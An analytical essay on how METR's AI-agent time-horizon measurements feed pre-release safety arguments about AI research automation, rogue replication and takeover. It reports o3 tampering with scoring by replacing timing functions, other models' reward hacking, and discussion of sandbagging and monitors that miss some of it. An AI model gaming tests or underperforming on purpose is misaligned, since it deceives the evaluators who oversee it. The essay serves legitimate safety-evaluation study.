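# Arguing from AI agents' task horizons in outside safety evaluations before release

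## What a time horizon measures and how it enters a safety argument

A time horizon expresses an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent here is a language model plus a program that lets it run commands, read the results and continue until it submits an answer. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be.

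METR first used time horizons to track progress. In 2025 it began using them in pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, in this case by an organization outside the company that built it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) presents its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a big step towards judging whether a new model, or the models soon to follow it, could pose a catastrophic risk. METR next assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

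We can conclude almost nothing about safety just from knowing that an agent does half of the tasks that take a person a little over two and a half hours. Any conclusion also depends on what the tasks were, who the person was, and above all how the activity we fear compares with the tasks.

### From tasks to a number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled a task suite, a fixed set of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are research engineering problems in machine learning from RE-Bench, each rated at eight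 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics processor. Code scores every task automatically.

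METR calls results from this suite Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0). In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1).

A task's length is its human baseline, the time people took on it. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, put them in the same computing environment as the agents, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. In RE-Bench, by contrast, the experts had a fixed eight hours, and the average score of those who used roughly all of it became the pass mark.

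When a task had no usable human time, METR's staff estimated one. They did this for 21 tasks in the original suite. In TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The upper end of the scale, which matters most for any claim about catastrophe, therefore depends largely on informed guesses.

Next, the agent attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, while METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, a run passes if it reaches a threshold chosen to represent human performance. METR's staff then look for reward hacking, where the agent passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the task as intended, and re-score clear cases as failures.

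What remains is a cloud of success rates against task lengths, and through it METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds h and β separately for each agent, and tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. To get the horizon for any other success rate p, set the left-hand side to p and solve for t:

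p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with h = 162 minutes. METR reported an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.82. Running the formula forwards, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.82 is about 0.184, and 162 × 0.184 is about 30 minutes. The same curve gives a success rate for every other length:

| Human time for the task | Success rate on the fitted curve |
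|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 20 hours | 16% |

An agent's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If the fitted curve holds for tasks as long as 20 hours, an agent with a 50% horizon under three hours still has about a one in six chance of completing one. Showing that a task is longer than an agent's 50% horizon is therefore not enough to show that the agent *cannot* do it.

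The curve also depends on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. This is mildly reassuring about the method for 50% horizons of several hours. An 80% horizon of 30 minutes is less reliable because it is at the edge of the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can correspond to a large change in minutes.

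### What the number does not mean

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task. It does not depend on the agent's own running time, though people often read it as the length of time an agent can work unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Stacking short tasks does not make a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

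A horizon also does not show how much work one can safely hand over to an agent. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, made this point in a January 2026 note for METR, explaining that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more because a failure is damaging or hard to notice. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation either. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix.

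Computing a horizon for high reliability does not solve this problem. The formula gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure is worthless. Kwa estimates that measuring a real 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them broken or mis-scored. Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall.

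A 50% success rate means something between being able to do half of the tasks and having an even chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The 16% in the table above may therefore mean that an agent can already do some 20-hour tasks but has no realistic chance on most. If so, it matters a good deal which ones it can do.

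The person in the definition is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues examined how much this matters using a handful of real software issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. The sample is too small to establish that this ratio holds generally, but if it did, tasks at a horizon of 162 minutes would take someone who knows the project between 9 and 32 minutes.

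Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Most of the suite consists of software tasks. When METR followed up in other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. An agent's horizon also can't be compared with a human's. Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to their own contractors and got a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues attributed this largely to a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving on, so a horizon above 90 minutes does not show that an agent has overtaken human programmers.

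### The two dangers

In its safety reports, METR ties the horizon to two threat models (specific accounts of how harm could occur), defined in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In *AI R&D automation*, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI, or otherwise set off very rapid progress. In *rogue replication*, AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut them down. METR regards both as precursors to an AI takeover. It considers the risk of takeover low if a model is capable of neither, though it allows for other routes, such as a model sabotaging work inside the company that built it. The assessment does not cover persuasion, ordinary misuse or help with biological weapons.

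METR concludes that a tenfold acceleration would require close to full automation of engineering, with very little human checking. Suppose an agent writes code instantly but a researcher must still read, understand and correct it. If that takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, the researcher's speed-up stays below ten. Rogue replication has no such numerical threshold, but METR expects it to demand high reliability in complex operations that opponents, such as police and fraud investigators, are trying to stop.

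Neither threshold is stated in hours of human work, so someone has to judge what time horizon would correspond to each. Either danger could also arise inside a company before it releases anything, so METR tries to put an upper limit on what the developer's models might do over the following months, as well as on what the model it is evaluating can do now.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. AI researchers borrowed the idea from other safety-critical industries. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments that a safety case for advanced AI could use. A developer can argue that safeguards would stop the system from doing harm (control), that the system would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference).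 The simplest argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed (inability).

An inability argument in their scheme starts with a red team, which plays the attacker and lists the ways the system, or people using it, could cause the harm. The red team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them would also fail to cause the harm. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained for them, and that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. The inability also has to last as long as the system is in use, and the red team has to be about as inventive as real attackers.

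Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as practical and potentially strong, but say they scale poorly because a sufficiently capable system will pass the proxy tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones will need something else.

Time horizons suit this kind of argument because they form a continuous scale. A single dangerous task that the model fails gives no idea of how nearly it passed. Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a "margin of safety", a distance between what the system can do and what would be dangerous, and they recommend measuring ability on a spectrum so that one can watch the distance shrink. An argument from a time horizon then has four links:

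1. The measurement is sound: the horizon is a fair estimate of how the agent performs on tasks like those in the suite.
2. The tests fully elicited the model: no one could get much more out of it with better tools, prompts, training or computing budget.
3. The tasks stand for the dangerous activity: an agent that fails at long tasks in the suite would fail at automating AI research, or at surviving on its own.
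4. The margin between the horizon and the danger level covers the errors in all of this, and any further progress during the period that the claim is about.

A wide margin can make up for a rough measurement or mediocre elicitation, but not for tasks that have little to do with the danger, because the margin is then measured on the wrong scale.

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and a safety argument has to hold at the upper end. Some known biases also make the estimate too low. Kwa and colleagues excluded failed human attempts when averaging completion times, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They think the time ratings for those tasks are probably too short as a result, which would make the agents look weaker than they are. That error is acceptable in a forecast meant to avoid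 exaggerating AI progress, but not in an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

**Elicitation.** The original paper describes its results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting its software to each of two models and made at most minor changes for the others. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay for the same task, so METR could have spent more, although most models stopped improving well before they had used up their allowance. In its current procedure, METR chooses a suitable agent program and fixes spurious failures on a separate practice set. It does not mention training the model on the test tasks, which Clymer and colleagues call the gold standard for showing inability. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately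 underperform. To address this, METR relies partly on the developer's statements about how it trained the model, which METR did not verify.

The link between the tasks and the danger is the hardest to test, though the evidence mostly favours METR. Real work is messier than the tasks in the suite. Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about eight percentage points beyond what task length would explain, so METR treats its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. That margin between benchmark results and real-world ability may not last, because success rates rose about as fast over time on the messier tasks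 as on the tidier ones.

The task suite also fits AI R&D automation better than rogue replication. It contains real machine learning research problems, so it bears fairly directly on AI R&D automation, except for research judgement. METR has since tried to test that too, in a new round of evaluations that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One of the added tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The original suite is much less informative about rogue replication. None of its tasks involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and very few penalise a single mistake, while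 an AI system in hiding would constantly face both conditions. It is reasonable to guess, but not established, that this makes real rogue replication harder than the tests.

The faster horizons grow, the more of a safety margin further progress uses up. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240), from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Later estimates show faster growth. With the TH1.1 task suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Part of the difference came from the change in tasks. The old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, and the new one lowered the estimates for older models while raising those for recent ones. Over six months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8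 if it doubles every 207 days, and about 4 if it doubles every 89.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this trend more than any single model's horizon, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models together. That is good enough for long-range forecasting. They estimate that if every horizon were really half as long as measured, agents with a one-month horizon would arrive only 0.6 years later. An error of that size is too large for a safety claim that covers the next six months. If the true horizon is twice the measured one and horizons double every seven months, the model is already past the point that the claim expected its successors to reach by the end of the period.

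## From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5: reporting a horizon, then arguing from it

METR published its first horizons for new models between February and April 2025, covering four models. It concluded very little from them and made no claims about the following six months or about successor models. In August, it used the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a premise in an argument whose conclusion covered models that OpenAI had not yet built.

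### February to April 2025

GPT-4.5 came first, and OpenAI (2025) summarised METR's findings in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (a system card is the document on testing and safety that a developer publishes alongside a model). METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and ran quick experiments with an agent program tuned for o1. It measured a 50% horizon of around 30 minutes, using a method it had not yet published. Overall, the results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1, in line with the benchmark figures OpenAI had shared.

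METR gave no verdict on catastrophic risk, cautioning only that outsiders who test a model after its training can give "limited safety assurances". Firmer assurances might need tests during development, tests for sandbagging and some allowance for known gaps in elicitation. OpenAI's safety advisers rated the model low-risk for autonomy after reviewing the company's own tests, so METR's 30-minute horizon was at most background to that rating.

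METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 4 April on METR's *Evaluation reports* page, some weeks after Anthropic released the model. Kwa and colleagues had already put the model's 50% horizon at around 50 minutes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later METR figures for the original suite of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. METR called the evaluation preliminary. In the opening lines, reproduced in PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, METR said it "failed to find significant evidence for a dangerous level of autonomous capabilities", though it thought the model impressive at AI research and development. Failing to find evidence of danger is weaker than finding evidence of safety, by an amount that depends on how thoroughly METR looked for it.

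METR thought its testing of o3 and o4-mini had been brief. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives the testing period as 15 days, while The Decoder gives three weeks. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR explaining that it had used only simple agent programs and expected higher scores with more elicitation effort. The horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini were therefore closer to lower bounds than upper bounds. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it also said that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage risk.

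That caution looked sensible once o3 was found to exceed METR's projections from earlier trends and to cheat on tasks. OpenAI estimated that o3 attempted reward hacking, successfully or not, in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but the rate varied a good deal between tasks. In one RE-Bench task, where the agent has to speed up an operation on a graphics processor, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. One method was to replace the timing functions with ones that recorded an implausibly short run.

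A model that manipulates one test to raise its score might also sandbag, or deliberately score low, on another. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it might not show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require examining the model's internal reasoning.

In *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter calculated that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, they would reach 16 hours within a year, at which point the HCAST tasks could no longer measure them. A finding that covered only the tested model would be out of date well before then.

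### The argument about GPT-5

METR published its GPT-5 report on 7 August 2025. It estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, and it reasoned from them roughly as follows:

1. AI R&D automation and rogue replication both require far more capability than current models have.
2. GPT-5 is an on-trend improvement over earlier models and falls well short of what either danger requires.
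3. The other evidence about GPT-5 gives no strong reason to distrust the measurement.

METR concluded that further "incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risk by either route. In November, METR recapped the argument more strongly, saying it had found it very unlikely that models would become dangerous in either way unless the trend broke dramatically or their architecture, tools or permissions changed. The August assessment also covered sabotage by a model inside the company that built it. METR left general sabotage out of its next report because it had struggled to decide which kinds to include.

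**The distance to the dangers.** METR's view that the dangers are far off is a judgement, since nobody has tested a model that can automate AI research. METR bases it on what such a model would have to do and on how earlier agents have performed outside tests. In November, it observed that agents able to solve many hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

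METR had also run its own randomised trial, described in its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August. Experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools made them faster. When METR ran an agent on a small set of tasks from the trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

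Those results support the view that a horizon of an hour or two overstates what an agent contributes to real work. They are much less useful for working out how long a horizon would be dangerous. The trial tested early-2025 tools in one setting, among people who knew their code unusually well, and a tool that slows such people down may still help a newcomer. METR came closest to giving a figure in November, when it judged that a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still be too low for either danger. That is almost nine times GPT-5's measured horizon. Because METR still considered 20 hours safe, the level at which harm becomes possible may be some way above it.

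METR measured GPT-5's horizon, and its conclusion that the horizon is well short of 20 hours holds even with fairly large errors in the measurements. Dropping seven tasks that METR considered faulty or ambiguous raised the estimate by about 28%, to just under three hours. METR later re-measured GPT-5 on the enlarged suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the original estimate by 55%, to about three and a half hours.

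The 80% horizon supports the same conclusion. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew about two and a half times, but the 80% horizon grew only from about 20 minutes to 26. Both dangers depend on reliability, so slow growth in the 80% horizon is reassuring if it is real, though some of the slowness may be an artifact of the fitted curve.

METR also gave GPT-5 two software projects that METR estimated would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells the user when and where to go stargazing, and the other was a text-based adventure game built to a written specification. METR graded the results by hand and reported that GPT-5 failed every attempt at both.

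GPT-5's failure on both projects is only weak confirmation of the fitted curve. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, the formula gives GPT-5 about a 14% chance on a 20-hour task. If it made five independent attempts at each project, it would fail all ten about 22% of the time. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, it would fail all ten about 74% of the time. The failures are therefore consistent with the curve, but also with a much lower ability. The projects do test a kind of work that automatic scoring covers poorly, and they would have been more informative if GPT-5 had succeeded.

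The word "on-trend" also matters because a model far above the trend would suggest that METR had missed some change in how developers build models, and would make any projection from past growth suspect. Between METR's reports on o3 and GPT-5, 113 days apart, the reported 50% horizon rose by a factor of about 1.5, almost the same as a doubling time of seven months would predict. The match is weaker if we use the o3 horizon of about 110 minutes given by Kwa and colleagues, which would make the rise only about a quarter.

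### Reading the reasoning and asking the developer

In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR addressed sandbagging and elicitation, two of the gaps its caveat had listed since February. METR now had access to the reasoning GPT-5 writes out before it acts, and used an AI system to review that reasoning. METR reported that the review helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and turned up many cases of cheating.

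METR had some evidence that such reading works. In a separate study, it gave models clues to questions they could not answer unaided. When a model had to reason step by step to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from its written reasoning that it had done so. An elaborate plan to fail convincingly at a long task would presumably leave similar traces, but a model that simply tried less hard might leave none.

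The monitors also miss some sandbagging. METR found that one built on GPT-5 caught 79% of artificial examples. GPT-5's reasoning also contained stretches of non-standard language, which are harder to interpret. METR had reason to keep looking, because its earlier work on reward hacking had concluded that models cheat even though they know users don't want them to.

Even a good monitor's value depends on how the developer trained the model. If OpenAI had penalised GPT-5 for writing down suspicious thoughts, their absence from its reasoning would prove little, and no outsider could detect the penalty from the reasoning alone. METR therefore introduced an assurance checklist of questions that only OpenAI could answer. The answers covered the capabilities OpenAI expected, the pressures in training, elicitation, and the model's tools and permissions. METR said the answers made it more confident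 that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

The measurement thus depended on the monitoring, which in turn depended on OpenAI's assurances. In February METR had called it promising for outside evaluators to verify developers' internal results. A checklist is more modest, since an evaluator can accept the developer's answers without verifying them, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A false answer can still be useful because it puts the developer on record, but only if someone eventually discovers that it was false.

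This also limits which models the argument can cover. METR has run several evaluations without any company's involvement, including one of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. In these cases the evaluator can still measure a horizon, but it cannot ask how the developer trained the model or whether better internal tools exist, so it has much less evidence to counter the suspicion that the measurement is too low.

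### What "incremental development" covered

Testing during development was still missing. A test of a finished model cannot rule out danger from whatever the company builds next, and METR tried to address this with its claim about further incremental development.

METR defined the term as an improvement in capability no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change to the model's architecture, tools or permissions that affects risk. The definition covers capability in general, but the horizon gives an idea of scale. If o3's horizon was 90 minutes, another proportional step would take GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. METR's assurance covered one such step, and it would take roughly five to reach 20 hours.

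The condition on architecture and tools matters even if a successor has a modest horizon. The successor might reason in a form that nobody can read, or have permission to change security systems without supervision. The evidence METR gathered on GPT-5 would then no longer apply to it.

As a forecast, though, the clause has almost no content. If "incremental" means "adds little capability", then it is true more or less by definition that incremental development will not produce a dangerously capable model. The claim would have held even if OpenAI had been weeks away from a breakthrough, because the resulting model would not have counted as incremental. People outside the company want to know what it may have built by next spring, and they can't learn that from the clause.

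It had a narrower use as a test of whether the August conclusion still applied. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, METR judged that it was a step of the permitted size and kind. But an evaluator can only run that check on a model that already exists, and by then a dangerous one may have been in use inside the company for weeks.

METR conceded the point in a footnote to the same November report. It wrote that claims about future models should refer to inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power, instead of the resulting capability, to avoid circularity. It promised to do this from then on, and its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers the following six months of development. A claim about a fixed period can turn out to be wrong, so METR now needed a forecast to support it.

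## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a safety conclusion for the next six months

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over the two weeks before OpenAI released it in November 2025. METR judged the overall risk of an AI takeover from agents that OpenAI might develop in the following six months to be very low, provided that progress stayed on trend. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. That fits past progress, and METR has not badly underestimated it.
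2. If OpenAI's models keep improving at a pace consistent with their past, their 50% horizon will still be under 20 hours six months later.
3. An agent with a 50% horizon under 20 hours is very unlikely to be capable of AI R&D automation or rogue replication.

METR backed the measurement with extra tests and statements from OpenAI, and the projection with statistics. Its view of what a 20-hour horizon would make possible rests mostly on judgement.

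### Was the model on trend?

METR called the 50% horizon an on-trend improvement because it fell between the predictions of the original paper's seven-month and four-month doubling trends. It was within the 95% interval of both predictions. The interval for the 50% horizon was wide, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the interval for the 80% horizon ran from 9 to 80 minutes.

With intervals that wide, only a very unusual model would depart from the trend. But METR pointed out that the errors for different models are highly correlated, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. The comparison between the two models is therefore more reliable than either horizon alone. It shows a small increase, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes in 104 days, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 14 months.

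CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares recent models on the same chart with the seven-month trend alone and finds o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all one to three months ahead of it. This is compatible with METR's description, because a model can be ahead of the slower trend and behind the faster one. But the two trends diverge so quickly that calling a model "on-trend" commits METR to little. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 and a four-month one by 8.

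Another outside critique, *How to game the METR plot*, concerns the tasks themselves. Only 14 of the tasks behind the chart take a person between one and a half and three and a half hours, the range that contains the estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Most of the candidates for those 14 are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering problems, and OpenAI has openly targeted both skills in its Codex models. The critique does not claim that any developer has trained models to improve its position on the chart. If such training did raise the score, the horizon would overstate the model's general ability, which is less harmful to a safety claim than understating it. But an on-trend result would then be weaker evidence that nothing important had changed in how OpenAI builds models.

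### Projecting the horizon to April 2026

METR used a bootstrap to set an upper limit on the horizons of OpenAI's next models. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the calculation. For each redraw, METR calculated a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years, then projected that horizon forward at that rate.

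METR also started its projection 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model internally for that long. This raises every later projected value by about 22% with a seven-month doubling time and about 41% with a four-month one. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything about such internal use. OpenAI later gave it confidential information that METR said allowed a more confident judgement.

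For each future date, METR took the value that 97.5% of the redraws fell below. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable extrapolations would give an upper limit below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as the outer bound for its argument.

Rough arithmetic shows how cautious these limits are. November to April is about five months, or seven with the 60-day shift. To grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes in seven months, the horizon would have to double every three months. If the model's true horizon was at the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, doubling every six months would be enough. The projection allows for very fast growth or a large underestimate of the starting point, but not for much of both. The 20-hour bound allows for more of both, since it covers a starting point at the top of the interval followed by a doubling about every four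 months.

Six months from the report's publication runs into May, which uses up part of that extra room. The bootstrap captures only uncertainty within METR's statistical model, such as which tasks happened to be in the suite, and does not account for a change in the pace of progress. METR said that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power, and it made the projection conditional on no such break. It also noted that it had been making forecasts of this kind for only about eight months.

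This condition excludes two causes of a large gain in capability, a breakthrough and an unusual increase in computing power, whereas the "incremental development" clause in the GPT-5 report excludes the gain itself. A model that went well past 20 hours without either cause would have proved METR wrong, but only OpenAI would know whether either had occurred. METR said it hoped to work with developers in future to assess risks based on their development plans and to catch trend breaks early.

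### From under 20 hours to low risk

According to METR, an agent at the limit of the projection would still have less than a 50% chance of completing jobs that take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a language model service that keeps running when hardware fails. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks such as building an expert AI for a new board game. METR had very few tasks as long as 20 hours. Of its five examples at that length, two were entirely hypothetical and the other three were at different stages of implementation.

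An agent with less than an even chance of completing a task may still be able to complete it. A fourfold gap between the two horizons corresponds to a β of 1 in the formula for the fitted curve, and at that slope an agent with a 20-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task one time in three. That success rate could be quite useful to a company that can run the agent repeatedly and keep the best result.

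METR therefore needed another premise, that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in the real world. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which summarizes METR's findings, reports that METR had seen no case where a benchmark like the time horizon significantly underestimated real-world ability in the areas of interest. Such benchmarks usually overestimated it, as in the vending machine example. METR therefore treated the projected horizon as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. It added that automating AI research, or surviving as a rogue system, looks much harder than a 20-hour task.

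The premise is more convincing for rogue replication than for AI R&D automation. An AI system in hiding has active opponents, and one mistake could end its attempt. Research inside an AI company, by contrast, is about the most favourable setting an agent could have. The researchers know the agents well, they can reorganise work around what the agents do best, and a computer can check the results of much of the work. The gap between tests and reality that METR observed with vending machines, and among open-source developers using early-2025 tools, may be much smaller there. It may also shrink as agents improve, and all of METR's evidence for it came from agents with horizons of at most a few hours.

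OpenAI's own tests provided separate evidence on this point. OpenAI reported modest improvements on all its measures of AI self-improvement, but none reached the level its safety policy calls High. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made what OpenAI called meaningful gains on one of these tests, a set of 20 real problems from OpenAI's research and engineering that each took a team more than a day to solve.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regular commentary on AI, reported those gains as a rise from 2% for GPT-5 to 8% and considered them a very big deal. He did not dispute METR's finding that the model was in line with expectations. But he noted that six months of confidence is not long, even if one fully trusts METR's judgement, and he worried that a series of individually acceptable steps would add up to something dangerous without any one of them causing alarm. This worry applies to the form of METR's argument,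 because METR can renew a six-month assurance with every release even as the models get closer to being dangerous.

### How far the number moves

METR checked several ways in which it might have underestimated the model. The two that changed the result most concerned cheating and faulty tasks.

An automated monitor searched 385 runs for reward hacking and flagged 27. METR's staff reviewed those by hand and judged 14 of them, about 4% of all runs, to be real. Scoring the 14 as failures lowered the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to the reported figure, and the top of the interval from ten hours to six. METR had found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Removing them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes with the cheating still scored as failure. With the cheating scored as success, it was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2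 to 17.4 hours.

METR said that even this last figure seemed far from concerning. That is reasonable for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself, but the safety claim was about models six months later. The last column below multiplies METR's projection by the same factor as the horizon. This rough calculation assumes that the growth rate and the relative width of the interval stay the same.

| Treatment | 50% horizon in November 2025 | Upper limit for April 2026 |
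|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
| Reward hacks counted as successes | 3 h 48 min | about 19 h |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

Either change alone leaves the projection under 20 hours, but both together push it well over. With both, a time horizon that starts at 17.4 hours, the top of the interval for the existing model, and doubles every four months would pass 20 hours in less than a month.

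There are good reasons to doubt the 26-hour figure. An agent that replaces the scoring code has not done the task. METR also looked for faulty tasks only among the failures, so removing them could almost only raise the score, as METR acknowledged. But the strict rule may underestimate the agent, because it counts any task the agent cheated on as one it couldn't do, even if it could have done it honestly. The fairest estimate probably lies between the first and third rows, where METR's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin than the headline figures suggest.

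If a model can complete nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can't set an upper limit on its ability. To find the highest horizon its suite could measure, METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Its horizon was about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. METR concluded that the suite was not saturated, which seems right for a model with a horizon under three hours. But the projected horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes was already around the highest the suite could measure, and 20 hours was above it. In its progress report for the same autumn, METR wrote that frontier models could already complete many of its tasks and that it was building longer ones.

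METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the units of text that it reads and writes) per attempt, the highest limit METR had used. The gains beyond five million tokens were modest, so a higher limit would probably not have helped much.

The check on agent programs was less conclusive. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction, which lets it keep working after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). OpenAI credited this ability with large improvements on its cybersecurity tests, where the model could use up to ten context windows. METR tried a simple program with automatic compaction and OpenAI's Codex program. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual program, and with Codex the horizon was under an hour.

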